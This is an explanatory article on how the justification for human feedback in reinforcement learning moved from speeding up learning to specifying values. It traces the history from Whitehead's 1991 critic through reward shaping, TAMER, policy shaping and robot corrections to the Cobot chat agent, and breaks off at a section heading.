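# How the justification for human feedback in reinforcement learning shifted from sample efficiency to value specification

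## Reinforcement learning and the two reasons for involving people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that handle objects, and chatbots. In the standard version, the score comes from a formula that an engineer wrote in advance. Since at least 1991, some researchers have also involved people in the training. These people may watch the program and approve or object, take over the controls, or pick the better of two attempts.

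The literature gives two reasons for involving people in reinforcement learning. The first is that a person can help the program reach an already fixed goal in fewer trials. The second is that the program learns what the goal is from people's judgements. The first reason was more common in early work and the second is now the usual one for chatbots, although the two overlapped for years and the first is still common in robotics.

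### Agent, reward and return

In a simple example of reinforcement learning, a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at one end. The corridor is divided into squares, numbered from 0 to 10 by their distance from the charger. The robot is the *agent* and the corridor is its *environment*. The square the robot is on is its *state*, and its *actions* are a step toward the charger and a step away. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number for what it does. In this example, the agent gets 1 for the step that reaches the charger and 0 for every other step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step toward the charger" or "toss a coin to choose the direction".

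Training pushes the policy toward a high *discounted return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from square 5 earns its reward on the fifth step, for a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. A robot that wanders and arrives on the twentieth step gets 0.9¹⁹, about 0.14. With γ = 1, both would get 1, so the objective would not favour the shorter route.

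This set-up is called a *Markov decision process*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six components: the states, the actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, the reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the discount factor. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, the transition function includes that probability. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

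Of the six items, the reward function is the one that specifies the designer's goal. If the designer moves the reward of 1 from square 0 to square 10, the same robot with the same learning algorithm will learn to avoid its charger. The reward function is also the agent's only source of hints while it learns, and these two roles can conflict. A chess program rewarded only for winning has the right goal but gets very few hints. Adding rewards for capturing pieces gives it plenty of hints, but it may then learn to capture pieces and lose the game. There are therefore two reasons to involve people: they can help specify the goal, and they can provide hints.

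### Why rare rewards make learning slow

Every step the agent takes while learning is an *environment sample*, and *sample complexity* measures how many it needs. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the minimum number of episodes (complete runs of the task) that an agent must collect to find a policy whose expected return is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. An older definition, due to Sham Kakade and restated in *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), counts the time steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one, and requires a bound on that count that holds with high probability. For a robot that can break things, this count of mistakes may be more relevant than the amount of data collected.

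At the start of training, the corridor robot has never received a reward, so it has no reason to prefer one direction over the other. Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* that even the best algorithms can then only explore in all directions until they find the first reward by chance. In 1991 Whitehead, then at the University of Rochester, worked out that Q-learning, a common algorithm, takes as long as a random walk to reach the goal for the first time if all its estimates start at zero.

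A robot that chooses each move by coin toss needs 110 steps on average to reach the charger from the far end of the corridor, ten squares away. From fifty squares away, in a longer corridor, it needs 2,550. If 55 percent of random moves carry the robot away from the charger, the averages rise to about 254 steps for the short corridor and about 1.25 million for the long one. When bad moves outnumber good ones, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the task, and Whitehead thought that bad moves normally do outnumber good ones. For example, a robot that assembles an engine by fitting parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than something helpful.

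The result depends on how the designer sets up the problem. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for goal-reaching tasks with deterministic actions, a simple change in the task's representation or in the agent's initial estimates makes the search tractable. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a small mathematical model that separates two meanings of "rare" reward. Their agent pursues a target and earns much reward only if it finishes close by, so few actions earn much reward, and the reward depends on a whole sequence of moves. Learning time rose exponentially with the agent's initial error and with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of time steps had little effect; delay mainly added a later phase in which the agent straightened its path.

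Whitehead attributed the benefit of a critic to the shorter delay between an action and its evaluation. If Vastola and Rajan's model is a fair guide, a human may help more by pointing the agent toward the few actions that lead to reward. The model is deliberately simple, though, and the exponential slowdown shrank to a polynomial one when conditions varied enough from episode to episode.

Running a million steps in a simulator may take few resources. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, mention that an agent may need millions of samples to learn a video game, which is tolerable because nobody gets hurt. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, contrast this with a driving agent, which should not learn by crashing into road barriers.

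The phrase "sample efficiency" has since acquired a second use, which concerns human input. In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise existing robot-training methods for low sample efficiency because they want to reduce the number of human interventions. Environment samples and *human labels* (single judgements by a person) are separate quantities, and a method can use fewer of one but more of the other.

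### What a person can contribute

Human input comes in several forms, all of which would work in the corridor.

- **Demonstration.** The person performs the task, for instance by driving the robot to the charger with a remote control, and the agent learns from the recorded states and actions.
- **Advice.** The person recommends an action for a given condition: "if the battery is low, turn left".
- **Evaluative feedback.** The person approves or disapproves of what the agent has just done, with a button or a spoken "good" or "bad".
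- **Comparison.** The person watches two attempts and picks the better one.
- **Correction.** The person changes the behaviour while it is under way, by pushing a robot's arm or taking over its controls.

The same form of human input, such as a correction, can serve different purposes. In the robotics systems that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, a supervisor takes over when the robot's exploration becomes unsafe or unproductive, and one of these systems stores the corrective moves as extra training data. These interventions don't change the task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a correction, such as a push, as evidence about the reward function the person has in mind. On their account, the robot should conclude that the person prefers the altered path to those that different pushes would have produced, and should apply that preference in its later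 behaviour.

### Two justifications, and a test that separates them

The *speed-up justification* for involving people is that they help the agent reach an already fixed goal with fewer environment samples. The *specification justification* is that their judgements define the goal. Surveys use this distinction to define their scope. Kaufmann and colleagues exclude "assisted" reinforcement learning, where outside information helps the agent with a task but does not define it, and reserve the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) for work in which the feedback defines the objective. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes human-in-the-loop learning as a way to accelerate or improve an agent's learning, and RLHF as a technique for cases where no reward function is available.

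In practice, one button press can both speed up learning and convey what the person wants. One way to separate these roles is to ask whether the person would still be needed if the agent had the correct reward function and could run unlimited trials without taking time, spending money or breaking equipment.

An agent given both unlimited free experience and the correct reward function would never need a person, because it would already have everything the person could have supplied. To identify why a person was involved, one can ask which of the two would have made them redundant. The person was there for speed if free experience alone would have been enough, and to specify the goal if the agent could have practised forever without knowing what to practise. One can then ask whether anybody could have produced the correct reward function without consulting people.

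In the first case, Knox and Stone's TAMER system, a person trains a program to play Tetris by pressing one key to approve of its moves and another to disapprove. Knox and Stone required a performance measure fixed in advance for their experiments, and Tetris has an obvious one in the number of lines cleared. A program that could play unlimited games would not need this trainer, and published results come close to testing this. *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework* (Knox and Stone, 2009) reports that human-trained agents averaged about 66 lines by their third game, when the most successful automatic methods had learned nothing. By 3,000 games, one of those methods was averaging 586,103 lines. The trainer's role was therefore to speed up learning, at least as long as everyone wants to maximize lines cleared. If the trainer preferred some eccentric style of play,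 no number of extra games would reveal that preference, and the same two keys would be specifying a goal.

Robotics has a version of the Tetris result in which engineers deliberately replace the human helper. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) call the supervisor a "human bottleneck" because of fatigue, delay and expense, and present a system meant to provide the benefits of correction with nobody in the loop. *UniIntervene++* has a second learning agent decide when and how to intervene, and keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. Replacing the person makes sense only where the goal does not depend on that person.

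In a well-known 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. Even unlimited practice would not have taught the robot to do a backflip without some indication of which movements counted as success. The judges therefore specified the goal, but only for this one task. A patient engineer could probably have written a passable reward function based on heights, angles and landings, so the judges were a convenient substitute for that work.

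A person who rates chatbot answers is harder to replace. Unlimited conversation would not teach a program which of two replies is more tactful or more honest, and nobody knows how to write a reward function for these qualities. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist where people can judge an output only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. In that case, the gift in the thought experiment cannot be described without mentioning people's judgements. This argument applies to the part of the rater's work that concerns how a system should treat people across many tasks, which is *value specification* as opposed to the *task specification* of the backflip. It does not apply to a sum or a computer program with a testable output, where an automatic check can replace the rater.

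Real systems often mix the two purposes. *CueLearner* (2025) describes methods that combine a reward from the environment with feedback from a trainer. The trainer guides the learning, and the environment's reward reduces the amount of human data needed. *Reward shaping* adds extra rewards to guide learning toward a goal already defined. In principle it is a way to speed up learning, but it can change the goal by accident. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it often makes the agent more likely to pursue behaviour that merely accompanies success.

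### Two reasons that serve either purpose

Two further arguments for human feedback recur in the literature, and both are compatible with either justification. One is that people who cannot program can still teach. At least a quarter of the trainers in each of Knox and Stone's two experiments did not know how to program. In the second experiment, where the agent had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the fifteen who had one, or slightly better. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that pressing a key to say "good" takes little more than knowledge of the task. Such a trainer might be reducing the number of trials the agent needs or telling it what to do.

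People can also judge what they cannot demonstrate. Knox and Stone give the examples of a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert to fly, and of robots with more actuators (motors and other moving parts) than a simple set of controls can cover. A spectator can still tell a good flight from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained by evaluative feedback outperformed its trainers at the task. Judging instead of performing helps whether or not the goal can be written as a formula.

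### Outline, 1991 to 2026

In 1991 Whitehead proposed an external critic to shorten an agent's search. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A year later Charles Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a software agent that learned from the reactions of users in an online chat community. Knox and Stone set out TAMER in papers of 2008 and 2009 and counted both justifications among its expected benefits. In 2011 two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which uses judgements such as comparisons instead of numerical rewards, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks. Jeon and colleagues offered a common account of the many kinds of feedback in 2020. The name RLHF came into use in 2021 and 2022 with work on language models, and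 ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022. In January 2026 Deng and colleagues still presented human guidance as a way to speed up a robot's learning.

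## Human feedback as a way to learn faster

A robot looking for its charger in a corridor cannot learn anything until it happens to reach the charger. A mentor who knows the way could comment on each move well before then. In 1991, Whitehead worked out how much searching such a mentor would save. Much of the later research also treated learning as a search for a goal that someone had already specified.

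### The external critic

Whitehead considered two other remedies first. A designer could start the agent off with a rough controller, but the designer must know about the task in advance, and the controller helps less when the task changes. The agent could also learn a model of its environment and practise inside it, but the model is useless on the first attempt because the agent hasn't yet found the rewards. Whitehead preferred to have the agent learn from others, as people do when they watch someone more skilled or listen to criticism.

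The analysis concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(x, a). Each entry is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state x and acts as well as it can afterwards. When an action leads to a new state y and a reward r, the agent adjusts the entry:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max Q(y, b)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions b available in y. If every entry starts at zero and only reaching the goal gives a reward, every update before the goal is first reached leaves the entry at zero, so the first search is a random walk.

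The cost of this random walk depends on how much room there is to get lost. Suppose again that 55 percent of random moves lead one step away from the goal and the rest lead one step closer. The farthest states are k steps from the goal, and an action that would lead beyond them leaves the agent where it is. With q = 0.45 and ρ = 0.55/0.45, the expected number of steps to get from distance j to distance j − 1 is:

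h(j) = (1/q) × (ρ^(k−j+1) − 1) / (ρ − 1)

The formula follows because an agent that steps the wrong way from distance j must first get back from j + 1. This gives h(j) = 1/q + ρ h(j + 1), so each extra layer of depth multiplies the expected number of steps by about 1.22. An agent that starts ten steps from the goal needs about 2,500 steps on average if the farthest states are 20 steps away, and about 146,000 if they are 40 steps away. These figures cover only the first arrival, from which the agent learns only the value of its last move, so learning the whole route takes longer.

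Whitehead's critic watches the agent and comments on each move with a fixed probability, P. The comment is a positive reward if the move was the best one available and an equally large negative reward otherwise. The agent stores these rewards separately from the ones from its environment, in a second table, B, as a running average in which old comments fade. It picks the action with the highest total of Q and B. Whitehead included the fading so that the agent could adapt if the task changed after the critic stopped commenting.

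Because the tables are separate, the critic influences where the agent goes but not what counts as success. The Q table learns only from the environment's reward, so when the critic leaves and B fades, the agent acts on estimates of the same quantity it would have estimated alone.

With this arrangement, Whitehead proved that the expected learning time is at most k × |S| × b / P, where |S| is the number of states and b the number of actions in each. This bound no longer grows exponentially with depth. In a two-dimensional grid, where the number of states grows with the square of the depth, it grows with the cube of the depth. A critic who comments on only one move in ten raises the bound tenfold, which is a modest increase compared with the time the random walk takes.

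Whitehead nevertheless found this result "somewhat disappointing", because the time still depends on the size of the whole space. The critic objects only after the agent has moved to a neighbouring state, where the comment is no help. If the agent can undo a bad move, the time no longer depends on the size of the space. In the example above, the agent needs an average of 1/0.45, or about 2.2, attempts to find each correct move, and every failed attempt takes two steps, the mistake and its reversal. Each step of the route therefore takes 2/0.45 − 1, or about 3.4, steps, and a goal ten steps away takes about 34. These figures are the same whether the farthest state is 20 or 40 steps from the goal. An agent that cannot undo its moves could give up after ten steps and start again, for which Whitehead's bound is about 222 steps.

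Much of this saving depends on Whitehead's assumptions that state spaces are uniform, every action is reversible and deterministic, and the critic is always right. Whitehead reported simulations in which the method tolerated noisy and missing feedback, but warned that a naive critic would bias the agent in the wrong direction.

An agent might not need an attentive critic if it can watch others perform similar tasks and learn from their experience as if it were its own. Whitehead showed that beginners who watch one another learn faster as their number grows, with learning time falling toward its minimum in inverse proportion to the number of agents. A skilled role model helps more. With one, an agent that can return to the start when it gets lost needs time proportional to the length of the route.

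Whitehead's learner still uses trial and error, even though the critic knows the best action and could name it. Whitehead argued that an autonomous learner should exploit outside help but "should not rely on it completely". This position makes sense only if the environment's own reward is enough to define the task.

### Lessons and advice

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) took up Whitehead's argument about how hard it is to reach a goal by luck, and added a teacher to show the agent how to get there. The teacher performs the task once from some starting point, and the system records the state, action, next state and reward at each step. Lin called the full record a lesson. The agent stores lessons alongside records of its own attempts and trains on both repeatedly, a technique called *experience replay*.

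Since each lesson includes the environment's rewards, the agent can learn even from a teacher who sometimes chooses badly. If a demonstrated move leads to a state that the agent has learned to rate as bad, the agent becomes less likely to make that move. Lin contrasted this with supervised learning, in which a program imitates its teacher's choices and therefore needs an expert. Lin argued that the difference mattered for robots because a person sees things that a robot's sensors miss, and the best action for the person may be wrong for the robot.

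Lin tested the method in a game on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent had to collect 15 pieces of food while four enemies chased it, and it could see only its immediate surroundings. The reward was 0.4 for each piece of food and −1 for dying. Lin recorded two lessons by playing the game, and collected all the food both times. The agents then played 300 training games, with regular tests on 50 others.

The lessons made almost no difference in an easier version of the game, where what an agent learned about moving north automatically applied to the other three directions. In a harder version without this shortcut, the taught agents learned noticeably faster than agents that replayed only their own experience, but their final scores were not significantly different. These results are consistent with the teacher helping by speeding up learning.

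Another robot had to dock with a battery charger, which meant driving into it to make a good electrical connection. Without a teacher, the robot failed to learn this because it quickly learned to avoid obstacles and then avoided the charger as well. After one lesson it could learn the task, and after four it learned rapidly. More practice alone might not have helped, since the robot was avoiding the only experience that would have corrected its behavior. The teacher still did not have to specify the goal, because docking already earned the reward and a robot that explored more persistently could in principle have discovered this.

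Faster learning can also reduce damage. *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching* gives this as a second reason to teach a robot, since trial and error "could be hazardous in a hostile environment". Lin made a similar point about experience replay, arguing that an agent that learns sooner makes fewer harmful mistakes in the process.

*A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992) presents a method in which a teacher helps the agent only when its performance stops improving. As *Bootstrapping Memory-Based Learning with Genetic Algorithms* (Sheppard and Salzberg, 1994) describes the method, the system monitors the agent's overall progress. When progress stalls, the system first resets the agent's eligibility traces, which are short-term records of which recent actions should share the credit for a reward. The teacher then supplies explicit actions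 to turn the learning in a new direction.

Sheppard and Salzberg's own teacher was a program. They first trained a learner to steer a simulated aircraft away from two missiles by copying whatever had worked in the most similar past situation. It had trouble getting above 45 percent success because it could start only from successes it had reached by chance. Sheppard and Salzberg then trained a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of strategies by selection and recombination, and gave the learner its successful flights as examples. When they waited to take examples until the genetic algorithm succeeded 90 percent of the time, the learner came close to perfect performance with 10,000 examples and did slightly better than its teacher. A program could do the teaching because the outcome of each flight showed whether a manoeuvre had worked.

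A written instruction can cover many situations at once, whereas demonstrations show what to do in particular ones. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch the agent and occasionally type a suggestion in a simple programming language. An observer of the corridor robot might tell it to move left whenever its battery is low and the charger's light is on the left. Their system translated the suggestion into pieces of a neural network and added them to the network that estimated the value of each action. Training then continued, so that experience could refine the advice.

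Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward. It helped at any stage of training, and later advice could add further gains. They measured the benefit by the environment's reward, so advice that lowered this reward would have counted as bad even if it reflected what the observer wanted.

### When praise changes the goal

The most direct way to use a person's approval is to add it to the reward. This is a form of reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. Suppose an agent starts in state A, can move back and forth between A and B, and receives 10 for moving from B to a goal, which ends the task. The discount factor is 0.95. To encourage progress, a trainer gives the agent 2 points of praise each time it moves from A to B and says nothing when it moves back.

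Going straight to the goal now earns 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5. Shuttling between A and B forever earns 2 points on every second move, for a total of 2 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 20.5, so an agent that maximizes its return will never finish. With these numbers, looping is better whenever the praise exceeds about 1.03, roughly a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

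Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that extra rewards must take to avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping theorem guarantees that the same policies are optimal with or without these extra rewards. The potential can be any function of the state. It works like height on a hillside, where the agent gains points for climbing and loses them when it descends.

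The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along any path. For an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later potential. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is bounded and equals zero at the end of the task. This amount depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return equally and leaves their ranking the same.

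In the example, the trainer can set the potential of A and of the goal to 0 and the potential of B to 2/0.95, or about 2.11. Moving from A to B still earns praise of 0.95 × 2.11 = 2. Moving back to A now brings a penalty of 2.11, which is exactly 2 when discounted by one step, so the loop earns nothing. Moving from B to the goal brings the same penalty, so the return for finishing goes back to 9.5.

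| Behaviour, starting from A | No praise | Praise of 2 for each move to B | Potential-based praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Shuttle between A and B forever | 0 | 20.5 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the rewards is safe for every task, apart from multiplying them all by a positive factor. Any other extra reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form.

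The word "bugs" only makes sense if the original reward is correct. If people are there to speed up learning, any feedback that changes the best policy is an error, even if they meant it. But a trainer who wanted the agent to move from A to B repeatedly would think the looping agent was obeying and the repaired one was ignoring their praise. The theorem separates guidance from the goal by cancelling anything the trainer might have wanted to add to the goal. It also has consequences for inferring a reward function from behaviour, which later mattered to a different line of research.

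Potential-based rewards cannot change which behaviour is optimal, but they can change how quickly the agent learns it. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a state is the best return obtainable from it. With that potential, the return for optimal behaviour becomes zero from every state, and learning is easy. A designer who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of the original experiments, on a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80 percent of the time, the potential was the negative of the approximate number of steps to the goal, calculated as the distance divided by 0.8.

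Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learning agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for state s. Given the same experiences, the two agents also choose their next actions with the same probabilities under almost all the usual selection methods. This kind of help from a trainer is therefore equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates, which later experience can correct.

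A poorly chosen potential could also slow the agent down, Wiewiora warned, because initial estimates strongly affect how long the first search takes. The best policy would stay the same, but the agent might take a long time to find it.

The theorem is also hard to apply to human trainers, because people do not give feedback in the way it requires. A trainer who says "good" when the robot approaches the charger would have to take back the right amount of praise whenever the robot retreated, and deduct praise again at the end of the task.

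### Combining a trainer with a coded reward

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone looked for practical ways to combine a trainer's approval with a reward function. Their earlier TAMER agents ignored the environment's reward and learned only to predict what the trainer would approve of. These agents learned quickly at first but were often weaker in the long run, as in Tetris. Knox and Stone described human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the environment's reward as poor in information but "flawless by definition". A trainer can judge the long-term effect of a move within moments, but may get bored, make mistakes or have low standards.

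Knox and Stone again used the task of the underpowered car in the valley. The agent loses one point for every time step, so the best policy gets the car up the hill fastest. They took two models of human approval, the best and one of middling quality, from earlier training sessions with 19 people. They combined each model with SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning, in eight ways, and ran every combination at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run.

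Three of the eight methods let the predicted approval influence the agent temporarily. One added it to the reward. Another, later known as *action biasing*, added it to the agent's value estimates only when choosing an action. The third, *control sharing*, took some actions from the model of the trainer and the rest from the learning agent. In each case the influence shrank by 2 percent after every episode, leaving about 13 percent of its initial strength after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. Knox and Stone required the human influence to recede so that the set of optimal policies would stay unchanged. The shaping theorem covers extra rewards that stay fixed over time, so its restriction does not apply to a reward that fades away.

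The other five methods built the approval more deeply into the learner, using it as an extra input, the starting point for the value estimates, a permanent addition to those estimates, an extra action to choose from, or the basis for a potential function.

Only the three fading methods collected more reward over the 500 episodes than unaided SARSA(λ) under both ways of setting the initial estimates. Action biasing did best overall. The potential function, which came closest to satisfying the theorem, had the least effect. Knox and Stone suggested that trainers mostly convey which action is better in a given state and reveal little about which states are better. A potential depends only on states, so converting the feedback into a potential may have discarded the useful part.

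Even a competent trainer's help could backfire if the agent started with very high estimates for all actions. Experience could only lower those estimates, so once the trainer's influence had led the agent to try the recommended actions first, they looked worse than the bad actions it hadn't tried. The agent then had to try the bad actions too before it could discover that the trainer had been right. Starting with low estimates made most of the combinations work better.

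Besides speeding up learning, a trainer can improve the policy that an agent settles on within any realistic amount of training. When Knox and Stone ran SARSA(λ) for another 500 episodes, it ended at about 99 to 103 steps per climb, depending on its initial estimates. With low initial estimates, almost all the combinations that had beaten it at 500 episodes were still ahead of it at 1,000. Knox and Stone still measured improvement by the time taken to reach the top of the hill, a measure they had not asked the trainers to define.

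Knox and Stone expected human help to be most useful when an agent must explore for a long time before it gets an informative reward, when it is likely to settle for a mediocre solution, or when the reward is noisy. In these experiments, all the human training came before the reinforcement learning. Their 2012 follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, let the trainer give feedback at any time while the agent was also learning from its environment. Because new feedback could arrive late in training, fading the trainer's influence on a fixed schedule no longer made sense. The new method adjusted that influence over time and across situations.

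### Policy shaping

To add human approval to a reward or a value estimate, someone has to decide whether "that's right" is worth 1 point or 100, and the best number depends on the task. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoided converting feedback into points by treating each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best.

Their method, *Advise*, needs an estimate of the trainer's consistency, C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal is:

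C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one net "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is the best, and two give about 0.94. If the trainer is barely better than chance (C = 0.55), three net labels give only about 0.65. The agent separately estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best, and multiplies the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose the corridor robot's experience gives "left" a 30 percent chance of being the better of its two moves, while two net approvals from a trainer who is consistent 80 percent of the time give it 94 percent. Multiplying the two figures for each move and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives "left" about 87 percent. If the robot's own estimate later drops to 1 percent, the combined figure falls to about 14 percent. Either the robot's experience or the trainer's labels can therefore outweigh the other, given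 strong enough evidence.

Griffith and colleagues tested *Advise* in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer whose frequency and consistency they could control. A person had labelled the best action in every state. The researchers scored each method by its total reward over 300 episodes, on a scale where 0 is the unaided learner's total and 1 is the maximum possible. With constant, perfect feedback, *Advise* scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Action biasing scored 0.58 and 0.16, and adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11.

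The advantage was smaller when the feedback was worse. With labels on half the moves and 80 percent consistency, action biasing scored higher in Pac-Man, by 0.25 to 0.13, and *Advise* scored higher in Frogger, by 0.22 to 0.09. The older methods sometimes did worse than learning without feedback. In one test with degraded feedback, control sharing scored −2.87 in Pac-Man, where *Advise* scored −0.01. However, the researchers gave *Advise* the trainer's true consistency, while they kept the other methods at settings tuned for perfect feedback.

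The method treats every disagreement between the trainer's labels and the reward as an error in the labels. Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer knows the right action and that noise corrupts the feedback before it reaches the agent. They also assumed that each state has a single best action. Where the games offered several, they penalized all but one by 10 points so that the environment's reward would agree with the labels. If a trainer consistently preferred an unusual style of play, the method would treat the labels as strong evidence about how to score points.

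### Human corrections in robotics since 2024

Environment samples are still hard to collect on physical robots, where every failed attempt takes up equipment and people's time. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL, a system that learns tasks such as assembling parts and coordinating two arms from camera images. An operator first gives demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over the controls when it has trouble. The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations and keeps training on both, much as Lin's agents replayed their lessons.

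HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as systems trained by imitation and completed its tasks 1.8 times faster. The operator's corrections led the robot to successful behaviour, and because it used reinforcement learning rather than only copying the operator, it could then find faster ways to do the same tasks.

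In this system, people first specify the goal by supplying labelled images, which train a classifier to recognize a completed task. The classifier's output becomes the reward. Operators then make corrections that help the robot get that reward sooner, but a clumsy correction doesn't change the definition of success.

Later systems start from robots with more prior training. *ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to refine a large model that had already learned to turn images and instructions into robot movements, while a person intervened when necessary. Across eight real-world tasks, it reached an average success rate of 96.3 percent within 45 to 90 minutes of practice. By 2026, systems such as *E2HiL* and *UniIntervene++* were also designed to save the operator's time.

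## Human feedback in place of a coded reward

In most of the systems described so far, the agent had a reward function and people helped it collect the reward sooner. Other researchers trained agents on people's approval and disapproval alone. An early example was the chat agent Cobot, whose users decided what counted as good behaviour. Knox and Stone's TAMER also let trainers decide this in principle, but in the published experiments the trainers taught a goal that the experimenters had already chosen.

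### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research laboratory Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between the rooms of a mansion, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. From September 1999, a program called Cobot was in the Living Room most of the time, along with the five to twenty people usually there. At first it only responded to users who addressed it. *Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an attempt to make the program speak unprompted in ways that users would find useful or amusing.

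Cobot's developers expected hand-written rules about when to make each remark to be inaccurate and soon out of date, so they had Cobot learn from users' rewards and punishments. This is the specification justification for human feedback, because even unlimited time in the chat room would not have taught Cobot which remarks people enjoyed unless somebody told it.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call is a word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agrees joins in. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted verbs such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals.

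Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) explain that users had different tastes, and that a few enthusiastic trainers would otherwise have dominated its behaviour. Separate policies also simplified the learning problem. Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month, and users would lose interest unless their feedback had a visible effect. Learning speed therefore mattered here too, but the scarce resource was human labels.

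The experiment ran for five months from May 2000. Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events, about one for every twenty actions, from 254 users. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and the policies Cobot learned for them stayed close to random choice. "User M" gave the most feedback, 594 times, and liked roll calls, which Cobot learned to choose for this user with probability 0.99. "User S" gave feedback 69 times and preferred comments on the social scene, which Cobot learned to choose with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. When either of these two users entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted toward that user's preferences.

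Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which in reinforcement learning would usually mean it was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues argued that average reward was a misleading measure of Cobot's performance. Users grew bored with things they had liked at first, although this was hard to quantify, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they wanted. Cobot's algorithm still treated their feedback as an ordinary reward to be maximized over time.

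### The problem TAMER was meant to solve

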